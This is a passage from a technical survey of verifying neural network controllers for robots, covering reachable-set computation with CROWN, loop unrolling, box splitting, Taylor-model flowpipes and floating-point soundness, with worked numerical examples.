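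Slack also accumulates over time, and past a threshold it makes the computed offset grow without limit. If we ignore the actuator limit, the largest offset of a doorway robot that starts on its line follows $e_{k+1} = 0.5\,e_k + 0.05$, which levels off at 0.1 metres. Suppose a verifier's slack raises the factor 0.5 to $a$. With $a = 0.9$, the computed offset levels off at 0.5 metres, which is five times too large but perhaps still usable. With $a = 1.1$, it reaches 2.9 metres after 20 steps and nearly 7 kilometres after 100. (The crude calculation for the doorway had $a = 1.5$.) In a real network, $a$ also rises as the set widens, because a wider set makes more neurons unstable.

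Nath and colleagues observed this kind of growth when they put a learned planner directly in the loop. The planner was a fairly small neural ODE with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its simulated trajectories stayed bounded, but its computed reachable set grew without limit. Even with just one evaluation per step, a verifier has to bound such a network's activation functions 76,800 times over 100 steps, compared with 1,600 times for a controller with 16 hidden neurons.

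The number of neurons is still only a rough guide to how hard a controller is to verify. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested six verifiers, including their own, CLIPPER, on 12 problems from an annual competition for neural control systems. One controller, which steers a unicycle model, has a single hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons. CLIPPER certified it over 50 steps in 79 seconds, and an older tool, CORA, did so in 13 seconds. Only 7 of the 500 neurons were unstable in CLIPPER's first pass, no doubt partly because the starting set was only 0.05 units wide in each position coordinate.

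The same comparison includes two controllers of the same design, with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. One controls the orientation of a rigid body with six state variables, and CLIPPER verified it in 3.5 seconds. The other flies a quadcopter with twelve state variables over a longer horizon. Two of the six tools do not accept sigmoid neurons, and the other four failed to verify the quadcopter controller. Akinwande and colleagues attribute most of the looseness in these benchmarks to the bounds on the equations of motion. Their algorithm can tighten a bound by splitting either a set of states or a neuron's range, and it never split a neuron's range.

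SaGe-MP verified a 12-state quadcopter with a 16-neuron controller, but comparing this result with the competition quadcopter does not isolate the effect of controller size, because the starting sets also differ. The competition quadcopter starts within ±0.4 in six state variables, and the SaGe-MP one within ±0.1 in three. Nath and colleagues also certified a planar quadcopter with 224 neurons in the loop, 192 in a learned model of its equations of motion and 32 in the controller, although they had to divide a smaller starting set into 25 parts. So a loop with a few hundred neurons can be verified, but the outcome depends on the dynamics, the starting set and the weights. Keeping the controller small is a cautious choice that limits one source of slack, because a 16-neuron controller can have at most 16 unstable neurons, however wide the set becomes.

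Verification time also depends heavily on the controller's weights. Two competition problems have the same robot, obstacle and controller size, but one controller had standard training and the other was trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input. CLIPPER took 865 seconds to verify the standard controller and 106 seconds to verify the robust one. CORA took 265 and 7 seconds, respectively. This suggests that training can make a network easier to verify without making it smaller.

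### Training with reachable sets

*Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains controllers on the verifier's output. Its program computes the reachable set under the current controller and takes two measurements. The first is the distance from the reachable set to the unsafe set, or minus the size of the overlap if they intersect. The second is the size of the overlap with the goal set, or minus the distance to it if there is none. Training aims to make both positive. A variant measures how far one would have to move a uniform distribution over the last reachable set to match one over the goal. Because the verifier is not differentiable, the program shifts the controller's parameters slightly in one direction and then in the other, recomputes the reachable set each time, and estimates the gradient from the difference between the measurements.

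Even when the reachable set overlaps the goal set, some trajectories may end outside the goal set. The program therefore finishes by dividing the starting set into pieces and keeping those from which the whole reachable set enters the goal. For a two-dimensional oscillator, this certified 60% of the intended starting set with the distance measure and all of it with the variant.

The method was slow even on toy problems. The oscillator's controller had two hidden neurons and the horizon was 15 steps, yet training took about 55 updates of 86 seconds each. Tighter reachable sets reduced this to 40 updates but raised the time per update to 115 seconds, so training still took well over an hour. The method can also stall. When Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to train a neural controller for car following over 75 steps, the computed sets were so loose that changing the parameters did not alter them,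 which left no gradient to follow. They instead used a neural controller for the first six steps and a linear one after that.

Their comparison controller, trained by standard reinforcement learning for the car-following task, had just 10 hidden neurons and was safe in 99.8% of 500 simulated runs, but its computed reachable set exploded after about 10 steps. A small network is evidently not provable by default, though the verifier was an early one and a newer tool might do better. Shen and Chou have since made the reachability calculation differentiable. By penalising wide sets in training, they obtained much tighter sets from controllers with two layers of 64 neurons, though tracking became slightly worse.

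Xu and colleagues also train with reachable sets, but they compute the sets backwards from the target, before any network exists. A backward reachable set contains the states from which some allowed input leads into a given set, whatever the disturbance. If the doorway robot, with a correction of at most 0.1 metres and a disturbance of at most 0.05, must end within 0.2 metres of the line, its last input must bring it within 0.15 to allow for the disturbance. This is possible from any offset up to 0.25. One step earlier, the limit is 0.25 − 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.3. The computed set must lie inside the true one, the opposite of the requirement in forward reachability, since otherwise it would include states from which the robot cannot be guaranteed to reach the target.

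For a nonlinear car, Xu and colleagues start from a feasible reference with known control inputs and linearize the equations of motion near each reference point. They bound the linearization error and add it to the disturbance. They then work back from the target. At each step, they shrink the current set by this combined uncertainty, find the states from which allowed inputs reach the shrunken set, and keep only those in an obstacle-free box. This gives a chain of sets $\Lambda_0, \dots, \Lambda_N$ around the reference, where $N$ is now the number of steps in the whole task. From every state in $\Lambda_k$, some allowed input leads into $\Lambda_{k+1}$ under every disturbance in $W$, and $\Lambda_N$ lies in the target.

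The chain supplies both the training examples and the targets. For each time step, the program draws 100 states from $\Lambda_k$, 60 of them near the boundary, where recovery is hardest, and trains on 70 of the 100. The network is free to choose any input, and the loss depends on where that input takes the car. Each set is a zonotope, meaning a centre plus any combination of fixed vectors with coefficients between −1 and 1. If the columns of $\tilde G_{k+1}$ are the vectors of the next set, shrunk to leave room for the disturbance, and $\tilde x_{k+1}$ is its centre, then

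$$d = \tilde G_{k+1}^{\dagger}\,\big(f(x,u)-\tilde x_{k+1}\big), \qquad \text{loss} = m + 0.1\,e^{\max(m-1,\,0)}, \quad m = \max_i |d_i|$$

The pseudo-inverse $\tilde G_{k+1}^{\dagger}$ converts the car's distance from the centre into coefficients. If $m \le 1$, the car lands in the shrunken set, so no disturbance can push it out of $\Lambda_{k+1}$. The first term of the loss pulls the car towards the centre, and the exponential adds a growing penalty once $m$ exceeds 1.

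This controller is larger than SaGe-MP's and much less general. It uses a separate network for each time step, each with four hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each network multiplies by $x_k - \tilde x_k$ internally, so a car exactly on the reference receives exactly the reference input. The output layer uses tanh to confine the correction to a learned range, and a final clip enforces the control limits. A new reference requires new sets and new networks, and training took 7 to 9 minutes for each of the three references tested. SaGe-MP, however, can reuse its controller for a new reference and needs to repeat only the verification.

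In simulations with the networks, all 1,000 runs from random states in $\Lambda_0$ reached the target safely for each reference. When one starting set was enlarged by 10%, 20% and 30%, all 1,000 runs from each enlarged set also reached the target safely. From one state outside $\Lambda_0$, the network brought the car to the target, whereas an earlier controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step found no input leading into $\Lambda_1$.

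Xu and colleagues give only a conformal guarantee for the trained networks because, they argue, reachability tools cannot handle as many time steps as tracking requires. SaGe-MP's proofs over 100 steps show that this limit depends on the network and the dynamics. The chain could also avoid the difficulty, because it would be enough to prove, separately for each $k$, that the network takes every state in $\Lambda_k$ into the shrunken version of $\Lambda_{k+1}$. Each check covers a single step from a known set, so looseness in the bounds could not accumulate over the horizon. A verifier would still need bounds for networks with 128 hidden neurons that are tight enough to fit inside the next set.

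## Computing reachable sets for the tracking loop

SaGe-MP has to bound the robot's state at every step, for every starting state in a box and every allowed sequence of disturbances. Nath and colleagues do this with software built to check neural networks such as image classifiers. The software computes guaranteed bounds on the output of a fixed formula, so they first have to write the feedback loop as one.

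### Unrolling the loop

A computation graph breaks a formula into elementary operations. Each node is one operation, and each arrow carries a result to the operation that uses it. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the example ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, which takes four nodes: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, add 3. The arrows must not form a cycle. A feedback loop creates one, because the controller's output changes the state, which is the controller's next input.

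Copying the loop once per time step removes the cycle. Copy $k$ receives the state $x_k$, subtracts it from the next $N$ reference points, passes the differences through the controller, applies the equations of motion and hands $x_{k+1}$ to the next copy. The chain of copies is a single function

$$\Gamma(x_1, w_1, \dots, w_{K-1}) = (x_1, x_2, \dots, x_K)$$

The reference enters $\Gamma$ only as constants, so the uncertain inputs are the starting state and the disturbances. Each disturbance is a separate input with its own interval, so one box of inputs covers every possible sequence of disturbances. For a robot with five state variables and a disturbance on each, a run of 100 states has 5 + 99 × 5 = 500 uncertain numbers.

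Unrolling is exact, so for any start and disturbance sequence, $\Gamma$ gives the same trajectory as a simulation. The looseness comes from bounding $\Gamma$ over the whole box.

### Straight lines around curves

The bounding method is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It bounds every nonlinear operation from below and above with two linear functions, over the range of inputs the operation can receive. This pair is called a linear relaxation. Linear functions are easy to combine and to maximise over a box.

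Suppose the input $y$ of a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Then

$$\alpha y \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues minimise the area between the lower line and the curve by using slope 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and slope 0 otherwise.

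The equations of motion also need relaxations. Between 0 and π the sine curve bends downwards, so the chord between the ends of the range lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Between −π and 0 the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. A range that includes both kinds of curvature requires two suitably chosen tangents.

A product of two uncertain quantities, such as speed $v$ times $c = \cos(\text{heading})$, has four standard bounds, the McCormick inequalities. If $\underline v$ and $\underline c$ are the smallest possible values, then $(v-\underline v)(c-\underline c)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

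$$v c \;\ge\; \underline c\, v + \underline v\, c - \underline v\,\underline c$$

The other three follow similarly from the other combinations of smallest and largest values. The gap between the product and this bound is exactly $(v-\underline v)(c-\underline c)$, so its maximum is the product of the two ranges' widths. For a speed between 0.9 and 1.1 and a heading within 0.2 radians of straight ahead, the cosine varies by 0.02 and the gap is at most 0.004. If the speed and heading ranges both double, the cosine varies by 0.08 and the gap can reach 0.03, about eight times as much.

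CLIPPER, the verifier of Akinwande and colleagues, encloses the whole term "speed times cosine" at once instead of relaxing its parts separately. On a unicycle model without splitting, this took 12 seconds, compared with 88 for separate relaxation, but the computed reachable set at step 15 had 3.3 times the volume. Other tools use polynomials instead of straight lines, for instance in Taylor models.

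### The backward pass

The oldest way to bound the values in a computation graph is interval arithmetic, which computes each node's range from the ranges of its inputs and ignores any dependence between those inputs. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between −2 and 2, even though it is always 0.

CROWN works backward from the output to the inputs, repeatedly replacing each quantity with an expression in the quantities it was computed from. The replacement is exact for additions and multiplications by constants. For a nonlinear operation, CROWN substitutes one of the two linear bounds, depending on the sign of the quantity's coefficient. An upper bound on the output uses the upper line if the coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. Where several paths lead back to the same quantity, their coefficients add up, so $x - x$ correctly becomes zero.

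For one coordinate of the state at step $k$, the pass ends with an inequality in the uncertain inputs alone:

$$x_k^{(i)} \;\le\; a^\top x_1 + \sum_{j<k} b_j^\top w_j + c$$

Its maximum over the box can be computed without a search, because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient takes its largest value and each input with a negative coefficient takes its smallest. This maximum equals the value at the centre of the box plus, for each input, the absolute value of its coefficient times half the width of its interval. A second pass gives the lower bound, and the two bounds together give the side of a box $\hat R_k$ in that coordinate.

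Zhang and colleagues derived CROWN for ordinary layered networks. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) extended it to arbitrary computation graphs, proved that the bounds are valid and released the software as auto_LiRPA. SaGe-MP depends on this extension because it lets the equations of motion and the controller share a graph. The controller's correction to the state can then cancel against the state itself.

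Relaxing an operation requires knowing its input range. The most accurate way to find this range is to treat the operation's input as the final output and run a backward pass from there. Each layer then needs a pass through all earlier layers, so the total work grows with the square of the depth. Xu, Shi and colleagues also describe hybrids that need less computation, including one that computes the inner ranges with interval arithmetic and runs the backward pass only for the final output.

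### A worked example

Take a system with a single state variable and a controller with two hidden neurons:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad u_k = -0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x_k) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(-x_k)$$

The state starts anywhere in [−1, 1], and the disturbance is at most 0.1 in either direction. One ReLU is active for positive states and the other for negative ones, so together they produce $-0.5x_k$, the same halving rule as for the doorway robot. If the state can be anywhere within $r$ of zero, after one step it can be anywhere within $0.5r + 0.1$ of zero. The true half-widths at steps 0 to 4 are therefore 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25.

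Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU between 0 and $r$, so it bounds the control input between $-0.5r$ and $0.5r$. It then adds the ranges, which gives a next half-width of $1.5r + 0.1$, so the computed set grows at every step.

For the linear bounds, start from the upper bound on the next state. ReLU$(x_k)$ has a negative coefficient, so it takes its lower line $\alpha x_k$. ReLU$(-x_k)$ has a positive coefficient and takes its upper line, which for a range from $-r$ to $r$ is $0.5(r - x_k)$. Collecting terms gives

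$$x_{k+1} \;\le\; (0.75 - 0.5\alpha)\,x_k + 0.25\,r + 0.1$$

The right-hand side is largest at $x_k = r$, where it equals $(1 - 0.5\alpha)\,r + 0.1$. The lower bound is its mirror image.

| Half-width of the computed set | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.85 | 5.875 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
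| Linear bounds, lower slope 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

With slope 1, the linear bounds reproduce the true sets and prove that the state is in [−0.25, 0.25] at step 4. With slope 0, the bounds are valid but do not capture the controller's effect. The first step gives 1.1 instead of 0.6, and the set never shrinks.

Zhang and colleagues' area rule only narrowly selects slope 1 here, because the range is symmetric. If the starting set is [−1, 0.9], the rule selects slope 0 for the first ReLU, and the upper bound after one step becomes 1.0, although the true maximum is 0.55. The rule minimises the area for each neuron separately, which may not give the best bound on the state. The extension α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to improve the final bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the adjustment can stop at any point without affecting soundness.

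The example also shows how much accuracy the hybrid loses to save computation. If a single backward pass runs from step 4 to the start with slope 1 throughout, but draws its relaxations over the interval-arithmetic ranges 1, 1.6, 2.5 and 3.85, the final half-width is 1.28. This is much better than 5.875 but still five times the true value.

The starting set accounts for only 0.0625 of the true 0.25, because its effect halves four times. The disturbances account for the other 0.1875, so even a robot that starts exactly at zero could end up that far away.

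### Splitting the box

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the box and bound each part separately. In the worked example, splitting at zero removes the looseness for any choice of slope. On [0, 1], neither ReLU crosses its kink, so both are exactly linear and the next state lies in [−0.1, 0.6]. The other half gives [−0.6, 0.1], and the union of the two, [−0.6, 0.6], is the true set.

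Branch-and-bound keeps a list of boxes still to be verified. It computes a bound for each box, discards the box if the bound proves the property there, and otherwise splits it in two and puts both halves back on the list. Once the list is empty, the property is proved for the whole starting box. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive. α,β-CROWN is built around this procedure and uses CROWN's bounds. In the usual sequence that Li and colleagues describe for control problems, it first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries to prove the property with a single pass of bounds, and starts splitting only if both attempts fail. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

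The choice of dimension to cut has a large effect on the number of boxes. The simplest rule cuts the longest side. A more informed one uses the coefficients $a_i$ that the backward pass has just computed and cuts the dimension with the largest value of

$$|a_i|\,(u_i - l_i)$$

Suppose a position coordinate ranges over 2 metres with coefficient 0.1, and a heading ranges over 0.4 radians with coefficient 3. The longest-side rule would cut the position, although its range times its coefficient is only 0.2. The same product is 1.2 for the heading, so cutting the heading should give a larger improvement. Li and colleagues usually prefer to cut the coordinate with the largest product, though they note that this does not always help.

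A verifier can also split on intermediate values in the computation graph. Splitting an unstable ReLU neuron by the sign of its input gives two cases, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to multipliers that add these sign conditions to the linear bounds. Sines and products have no such obvious split point, so *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends the method to them with a precomputed table of good split points.

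CLIPPER can also cut the set of states at an intermediate time step, but must then recompute all later ranges separately for each half. On two competition problems, with 96 pieces allowed in each case, intermediate cuts gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting the starting set alone, and took 15% to 25% longer.

Splitting scales badly with dimension. Cutting each of a quadcopter's twelve state variables once produces 4,096 boxes, and subdividing the hundreds of disturbance inputs this way is infeasible. SaGe-MP does not use branch-and-bound. Nath and colleagues divide the starting set into a few equal parts (four for the 12-state quadcopter) and mention branch-and-bound as a possible way to tighten their sets.

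### One step at a time or the whole run at once

Instead of analyzing an unrolled graph, a verifier can bound a single copy of the loop, enclose the result in a box, and use that box as the starting set for the next copy. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls this concrete reachability, and calls analyzing several copies together symbolic reachability. An analysis whose graph covers every step from the start is usually called one-shot.

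The step-by-step method loses accuracy whenever a box fits the reachable set poorly. This wrapping error is absent from the worked example because an interval is the right shape in one dimension. In two dimensions, suppose the possible states form a square with half-width 1, and the motion rotates it by 45° at every step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has half-width 1.41. The next step rotates that whole box, so the new box has half-width 2. After eight steps the half-width is 16, even though the true square is back where it started. A backward pass through all eight steps multiplies the rotations together, which gives a full turn, so it returns a half-width of exactly 1.

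Robots that turn produce this kind of rotation. CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes, while CORA uses zonotopes, which can rotate with the set. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason CORA did better on the unicycle and on two navigation problems.

One-shot analysis takes more time and memory than the step-by-step method. Bounding step $k$ requires a graph with $k$ copies of the loop, so bounding each of 52 steps from the start requires 1,378 copies in total, compared with 52 for the step-by-step method. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, measured the difference on a wheeled robot that steers past two round obstacles in 52 steps. The robot's controller has 70 hidden neurons, and the analysis ran on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

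The one-shot computation gave tight sets but ran out of memory after 390 seconds, when it had computed 40 of them. Step-by-step analysis verified the robot only after Rober and How divided the starting set, by trial and error, into 648 pieces. That took 540 seconds and all the available memory. A fixed schedule that ran a ten-step symbolic calculation every ten steps finished in under 10 seconds, but two of its sets overlapped an obstacle.

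Their own method, CARV, relies on the fact that a loose set is harmless when it is far from any obstacle. It computes one-step sets, which take little computation, until one violates a constraint, and only then recomputes that set over a longer interval. For this robot, the one-step sets sufficed until step 35, and the whole verification took 9 seconds. The fixed schedule succeeded with only one of the interval lengths tested, eight steps, whereas CARV succeeded with every maximum length from eight upwards. With a maximum length of 24 steps, CARV still verified the robot after both obstacles' radii had grown by 0.29, compared with 0.11 for the partitioned method and a limit of 0.33 for any method that uses boxes.

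Nath and colleagues use the one-shot method over 100 steps, with up to 224 neurons in each copy of the loop. Rober and How ran out of memory with this method, but Nath and colleagues' computer had twice as much memory and a modern graphics processor. The feasible horizon therefore depends on the hardware as well as the method. The accuracy of the one-shot method is also limited by the accuracy of its inner ranges. For example, CLIPPER first computes step-by-step boxes and then draws the relaxations for its symbolic analysis over them, which brings back some of the wrapping error.

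### The containment checks

The computed boxes $\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_K$ must satisfy the two containments of the reach-avoid property, $\hat R_k \subseteq S$ at every step and $\hat R_K \subseteq X_G$ at the last. If the goal is also a box, each lower bound of $\hat R_K$ must be at least the goal's lower limit and each upper bound at most its upper limit. Speed limits need a similar comparison. For a round obstacle with centre $o$ and radius $\rho$, moving each coordinate of $o$ to the closest value inside the position box gives the point of the box nearest to $o$. If that point is more than $\rho$ from $o$, the whole box is clear of the obstacle. When the state describes only the robot's centre, $\rho$ must include the robot's own size.

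If the engineer divided the starting set, each part has its own sequence of boxes. Together, the parts must cover $X_I$, and every sequence must pass both checks. If one part fails, the proof still holds for the others.

Boxes can fail these checks even when the linear bounds are tight. If the robot drives diagonally and may be slightly early or late, its possible positions form a thin diagonal strip. The upright box around the strip has two empty corners, and an obstacle in either corner makes the check fail. The engineer can avoid this by also bounding other directions, such as the sum and difference of the two position coordinates. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) states its reachability result for an arbitrary list of directions, although its experiments use only the coordinate axes. The engineer can instead add the distance to the obstacle as an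 output of the graph and bound it directly, so that the correlation between the coordinates is not lost before the check.

### Large networks once, small networks a hundred times

Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core, and a hundred copies of a 16-neuron controller contain only 1,600. They estimate that CROWN's computation grows as $m^2n^3$ for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, so 200 layers of 8 neurons need about 1/800 as much as 4 layers of 1,024. The long chain runs poorly in parallel because its layers must be processed in order, and the equations of motion add operations, but the main difficulty is that the bounds are loose.

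The image classifiers in those tests run once per input, and the proof only has to show that the correct class scores higher than another. The input sets are also small. For the network with more than 10,000 neurons, the average change that CROWN could certify was 0.0011 per pixel when all pixels could change at once. By contrast, a starting set for a quadcopter may extend 0.1 in several state variables.

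In a loop, slack compounds from step to step, as with the doorway robot. For products and sines, it also grows faster than the width of the set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computed half-width follows

$$r_{k+1} = 0.5\,r_k + 0.1 + 0.5\,r_k^2$$

where the last term stands for the relaxation error of the equations of motion. If the starting half-width is 0.7, the sets shrink and settle near 0.28. If it is 0.75, they grow without limit, although the true system may be just as stable. A small increase in the starting set, the disturbance or the controller's slack can therefore turn a comfortable proof into none at all.

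Splitting is also less effective in a loop. In a single pass, each unstable neuron needs its sign fixed only once, but the unrolled graph repeats the neuron at every time step with a different input, so fixing its sign at step 3 does not fix it at step 4. A controller with 16 neurons can have 1,600 places to split over 100 steps.

Attaching a strong network verifier to a separate dynamics tool does not overcome this. In Akinwande and colleagues' comparison on the 12 competition problems, CROWN-Reach, which uses α,β-CROWN for the controller and analyses the motion separately, produced usable results on four, whereas CLIPPER, which puts both in one graph, did so on ten. The separation explains only part of the difference, because immrax also treats the two separately and produced usable results on seven.

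### Rounding errors

The theorems behind CROWN and auto_LiRPA hold for exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) distinguishes rounding in the network's calculations when it runs from rounding in the certifier's calculations when it computes the bounds.

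Rounding can invalidate a certificate in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs on which a trained network violated a property that a verifier had declared proved. A common remedy for verifiers is interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) uses interval arithmetic for this purpose.

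Outward rounding ensures that the bounds contain the exact real-number result, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the bounds may still miss the result that the deployed network computes. In double precision, evaluated from left to right, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 because $2^{53} + 1$ rounds to $2^{53}$, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order of additions from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and behave one way in exact arithmetic and another when deployed. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed behaviour.

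Those networks were deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary rounding errors are much smaller. A single-precision operation has a relative error of at most about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. In a tracking loop, the controller's rounding acts like a small additional disturbance, which can be included in $W$ if it can be bounded. In the worked example, an extra disturbance of $10^{-5}$ per step would widen the sets by less than $2 \times 10^{-5}$, because the controller halves old errors at each step. That wouldn't matter for a robot with centimetres of clearance, but it could change the result of a check in which the computed set almost touches an obstacle. The verifier's own rounding needs separate treatment. Nath and colleagues do not discuss either kind of rounding, so their proofs assume exact arithmetic even though they were computed with inexact arithmetic.

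A small controller makes this gap easier to close. Szász and colleagues prove, for sums, that standard interval arithmetic bounds the deployed result if the order and precision of the operations are known. A network with 16 hidden neurons needs no parallel hardware, so the engineer can fix the order and precision on the robot's processor and verify the calculation exactly as it will run.

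## Continuous time, and reachable sets in training and online planning

Nath and colleagues prove safety only at each time step, not between steps. Their wheeled robot uses steps of 0.1 seconds, so at 1 m/s it travels 10 centimetres between them. Their quadcopters use steps of 0.05 seconds.

If the robot never exceeds 1 m/s, it is always within 5 centimetres of its position at the nearest check, so enlarging every obstacle by 5 centimetres before the check rules out collisions between checks as well. This reduces the free space. In a doorway with 0.2 metres of clearance on either side of the line, the clearance shrinks to 0.15 metres. Other constraints, such as a limit on a quadcopter's tilt, need their own bounds on how fast the quantity can change.

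The equations of motion introduce a separate error. SaGe-MP uses a forward-Euler model of its wheeled robot, which moves the robot straight ahead for 0.1 seconds and only then applies the new heading. A real robot that drives at 1 m/s while turning at 1 radian per second follows an arc and ends each step about 5 millimetres to the side of the model's position. Without feedback, the model is about 10 centimetres off after half a circle. The computed sets enclose the model's positions, so they may not contain the real robot's position even at the time steps. In this example, adding 5 millimetres per step to the disturbance bound would cover the error.

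A continuous-time analysis avoids both problems because it works from the differential equation and encloses the state at every instant. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual scheme for a robot with a neural controller. The analysis bounds the controller's output over the current set of states, encloses all motion until the next control update, and then repeats these steps from the set that encloses the states at that update.

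### Taylor models and the Picard check

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial $p$ and an interval $I$, called the remainder. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan (2012), in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, use Taylor models to enclose the solutions of a differential equation $\dot x = f(x)$ over a short time step $h$:

$$x(\tau) \in p(x_0, \tau) + I \quad \text{for every } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and } 0 \le \tau \le h$$

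The polynomial describes how the state depends on the starting state and on time, and the remainder bounds the polynomial's error. Bounding the right-hand side over all $\tau$ from 0 to $h$ gives a set that contains the whole motion during the step. Setting $\tau = h$ gives the starting set for the next step. The resulting sequence of sets is a flowpipe.

To find $p$, rewrite the differential equation as an integral. The solution is the one function that the Picard operator leaves unchanged:

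$$P(g)(x_0,\tau) = x_0 + \int_0^\tau f\big(g(x_0,s)\big)\,ds$$

Picard iteration starts with the constant guess $g = x_0$ and applies $P$ repeatedly, dropping terms above a chosen degree. For $\dot x = -x$ with $x_0$ anywhere in [−1, 1] and a step of 0.1, one application gives $p = x_0(1-\tau)$, a close approximation to the solution.

The remainder starts as a guess, say $I = [-0.01, 0.01]$. Applying $P$ to $p + I$ gives $x_0(1-\tau+\tau^2/2)$ with an error of at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The result differs from $p$ by at most 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006, so it lies inside $p + I$. Passing this test, called the contractive check, proves that $p + I$ contains the solution. *Flow\* 1.2* (Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám) derives this from Schauder's fixed-point theorem. If $P$ maps the functions inside $p + I$ back into $p + I$, one of them is a fixed point of $P$, and the only fixed point is the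 solution. Repeating the calculation tightens the remainder to about 0.0056, compared with a true maximum error of 0.0048.

The first guess can be arbitrary, because a bad guess only fails the check. A guess of 0.004 would return 0.0054, which is larger, so the program would enlarge the guess and try again. If the step is too long, no guess passes and the step must be shortened. With $h = 1$, the check in this example requires $0.5 + r \le r$, which is impossible.

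Shen and Chou's software DiffReach runs this calculation on a graphics processor. Ordinary Taylor models suit such hardware badly because the number of polynomial terms grows quickly with the degree and the number of variables. DiffReach allows only linear terms and, optionally, products of time with each variable. A quadrotor with 12 state variables then needs at most 27 coefficients per variable, compared with 105 for a full quadratic, and a system with 72 variables needs at most 147 instead of 2,775. The remainder has to cover the omitted terms, which are small if the steps are short.

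### A controller that updates at intervals

A digital controller reads the state, computes an input and holds it until the next update. To model this, DiffReach uses CROWN at each update to bound the controller's output over the current Taylor model. It then treats the input as extra state variables with zero rate of change and runs the Picard calculation in small steps until the next update.

A Taylor model could in principle pass through the controller as well, but Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) point out in *POLAR* that standard Taylor-model arithmetic makes the remainder grow rapidly inside a network and cannot handle activation functions with kinks, such as ReLU. They combine this arithmetic with a different kind of polynomial and a more careful treatment of remainders. Shen and Chou chose CROWN because its backward pass takes later layers into account when it bounds earlier ones.

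The two calculations need a common format. A linear Taylor model amounts to an upper and a lower linear bound with the same slope, but CROWN's bounds usually have different slopes. DiffReach makes CROWN use the same slope for both bounds, so the controller's output is also a linear Taylor model in the same variables as the state.

The two-neuron controller from the worked example, whose output is always $-0.5x$, illustrates the benefit. Suppose it steers a system $\dot x = u$ and updates once per second. From a start in [−1, 1], the true state after one second lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. A method that passes on only the range of $u$ gives [−1.5, 1.5], because it ignores how $u$ depends on $x$. With a shared slope, CROWN bounds $u$ to within 0.25 of $-0.5x$. The state after one second is then within 0.25 of $0.5x$, so the computed set is [−0.75, 0.75]. Separate slopes could have given the exact set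 here, so the common format loses some tightness, but far less than an interval does.

Shen and Chou present this as an advance over earlier methods that combine Taylor models with network bounds, including POLAR. They say these methods typically convert to intervals between the two. That description does not fit POLAR's successor, POLAR-Express, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues classify among the tools that carry dependencies through the network and from one control step to the next. DiffReach's clearer contribution is to keep the dependencies in a form that a GPU can process in large batches and a training program can differentiate.

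DiffReach also accounts for disturbances less fully than it appears to, because its equations have no disturbance term. It puts all uncertainty, whether from sensors, model errors or outside forces, into a box around the starting state. Its sets therefore don't cover a gust halfway through the horizon unless the engineer adds it to the equations. SaGe-MP allows a new disturbance at every step.

### Speed and tightness

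DiffReach needs no flowpipe for discrete-time models. It bounds one step at a time, as Li and colleagues describe for auto_LiRPA, but passes a linear Taylor model from each step to the next instead of a box. Shen and Chou compared it with a CROWN implementation that bounds all steps jointly, on 128 random starting sets with a 10-step horizon and a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons. DiffReach was about 100 times faster, but CROWN's sets were slightly tighter. Because the network had random weights, the test is better evidence of computing speed than of tightness on a trained model.

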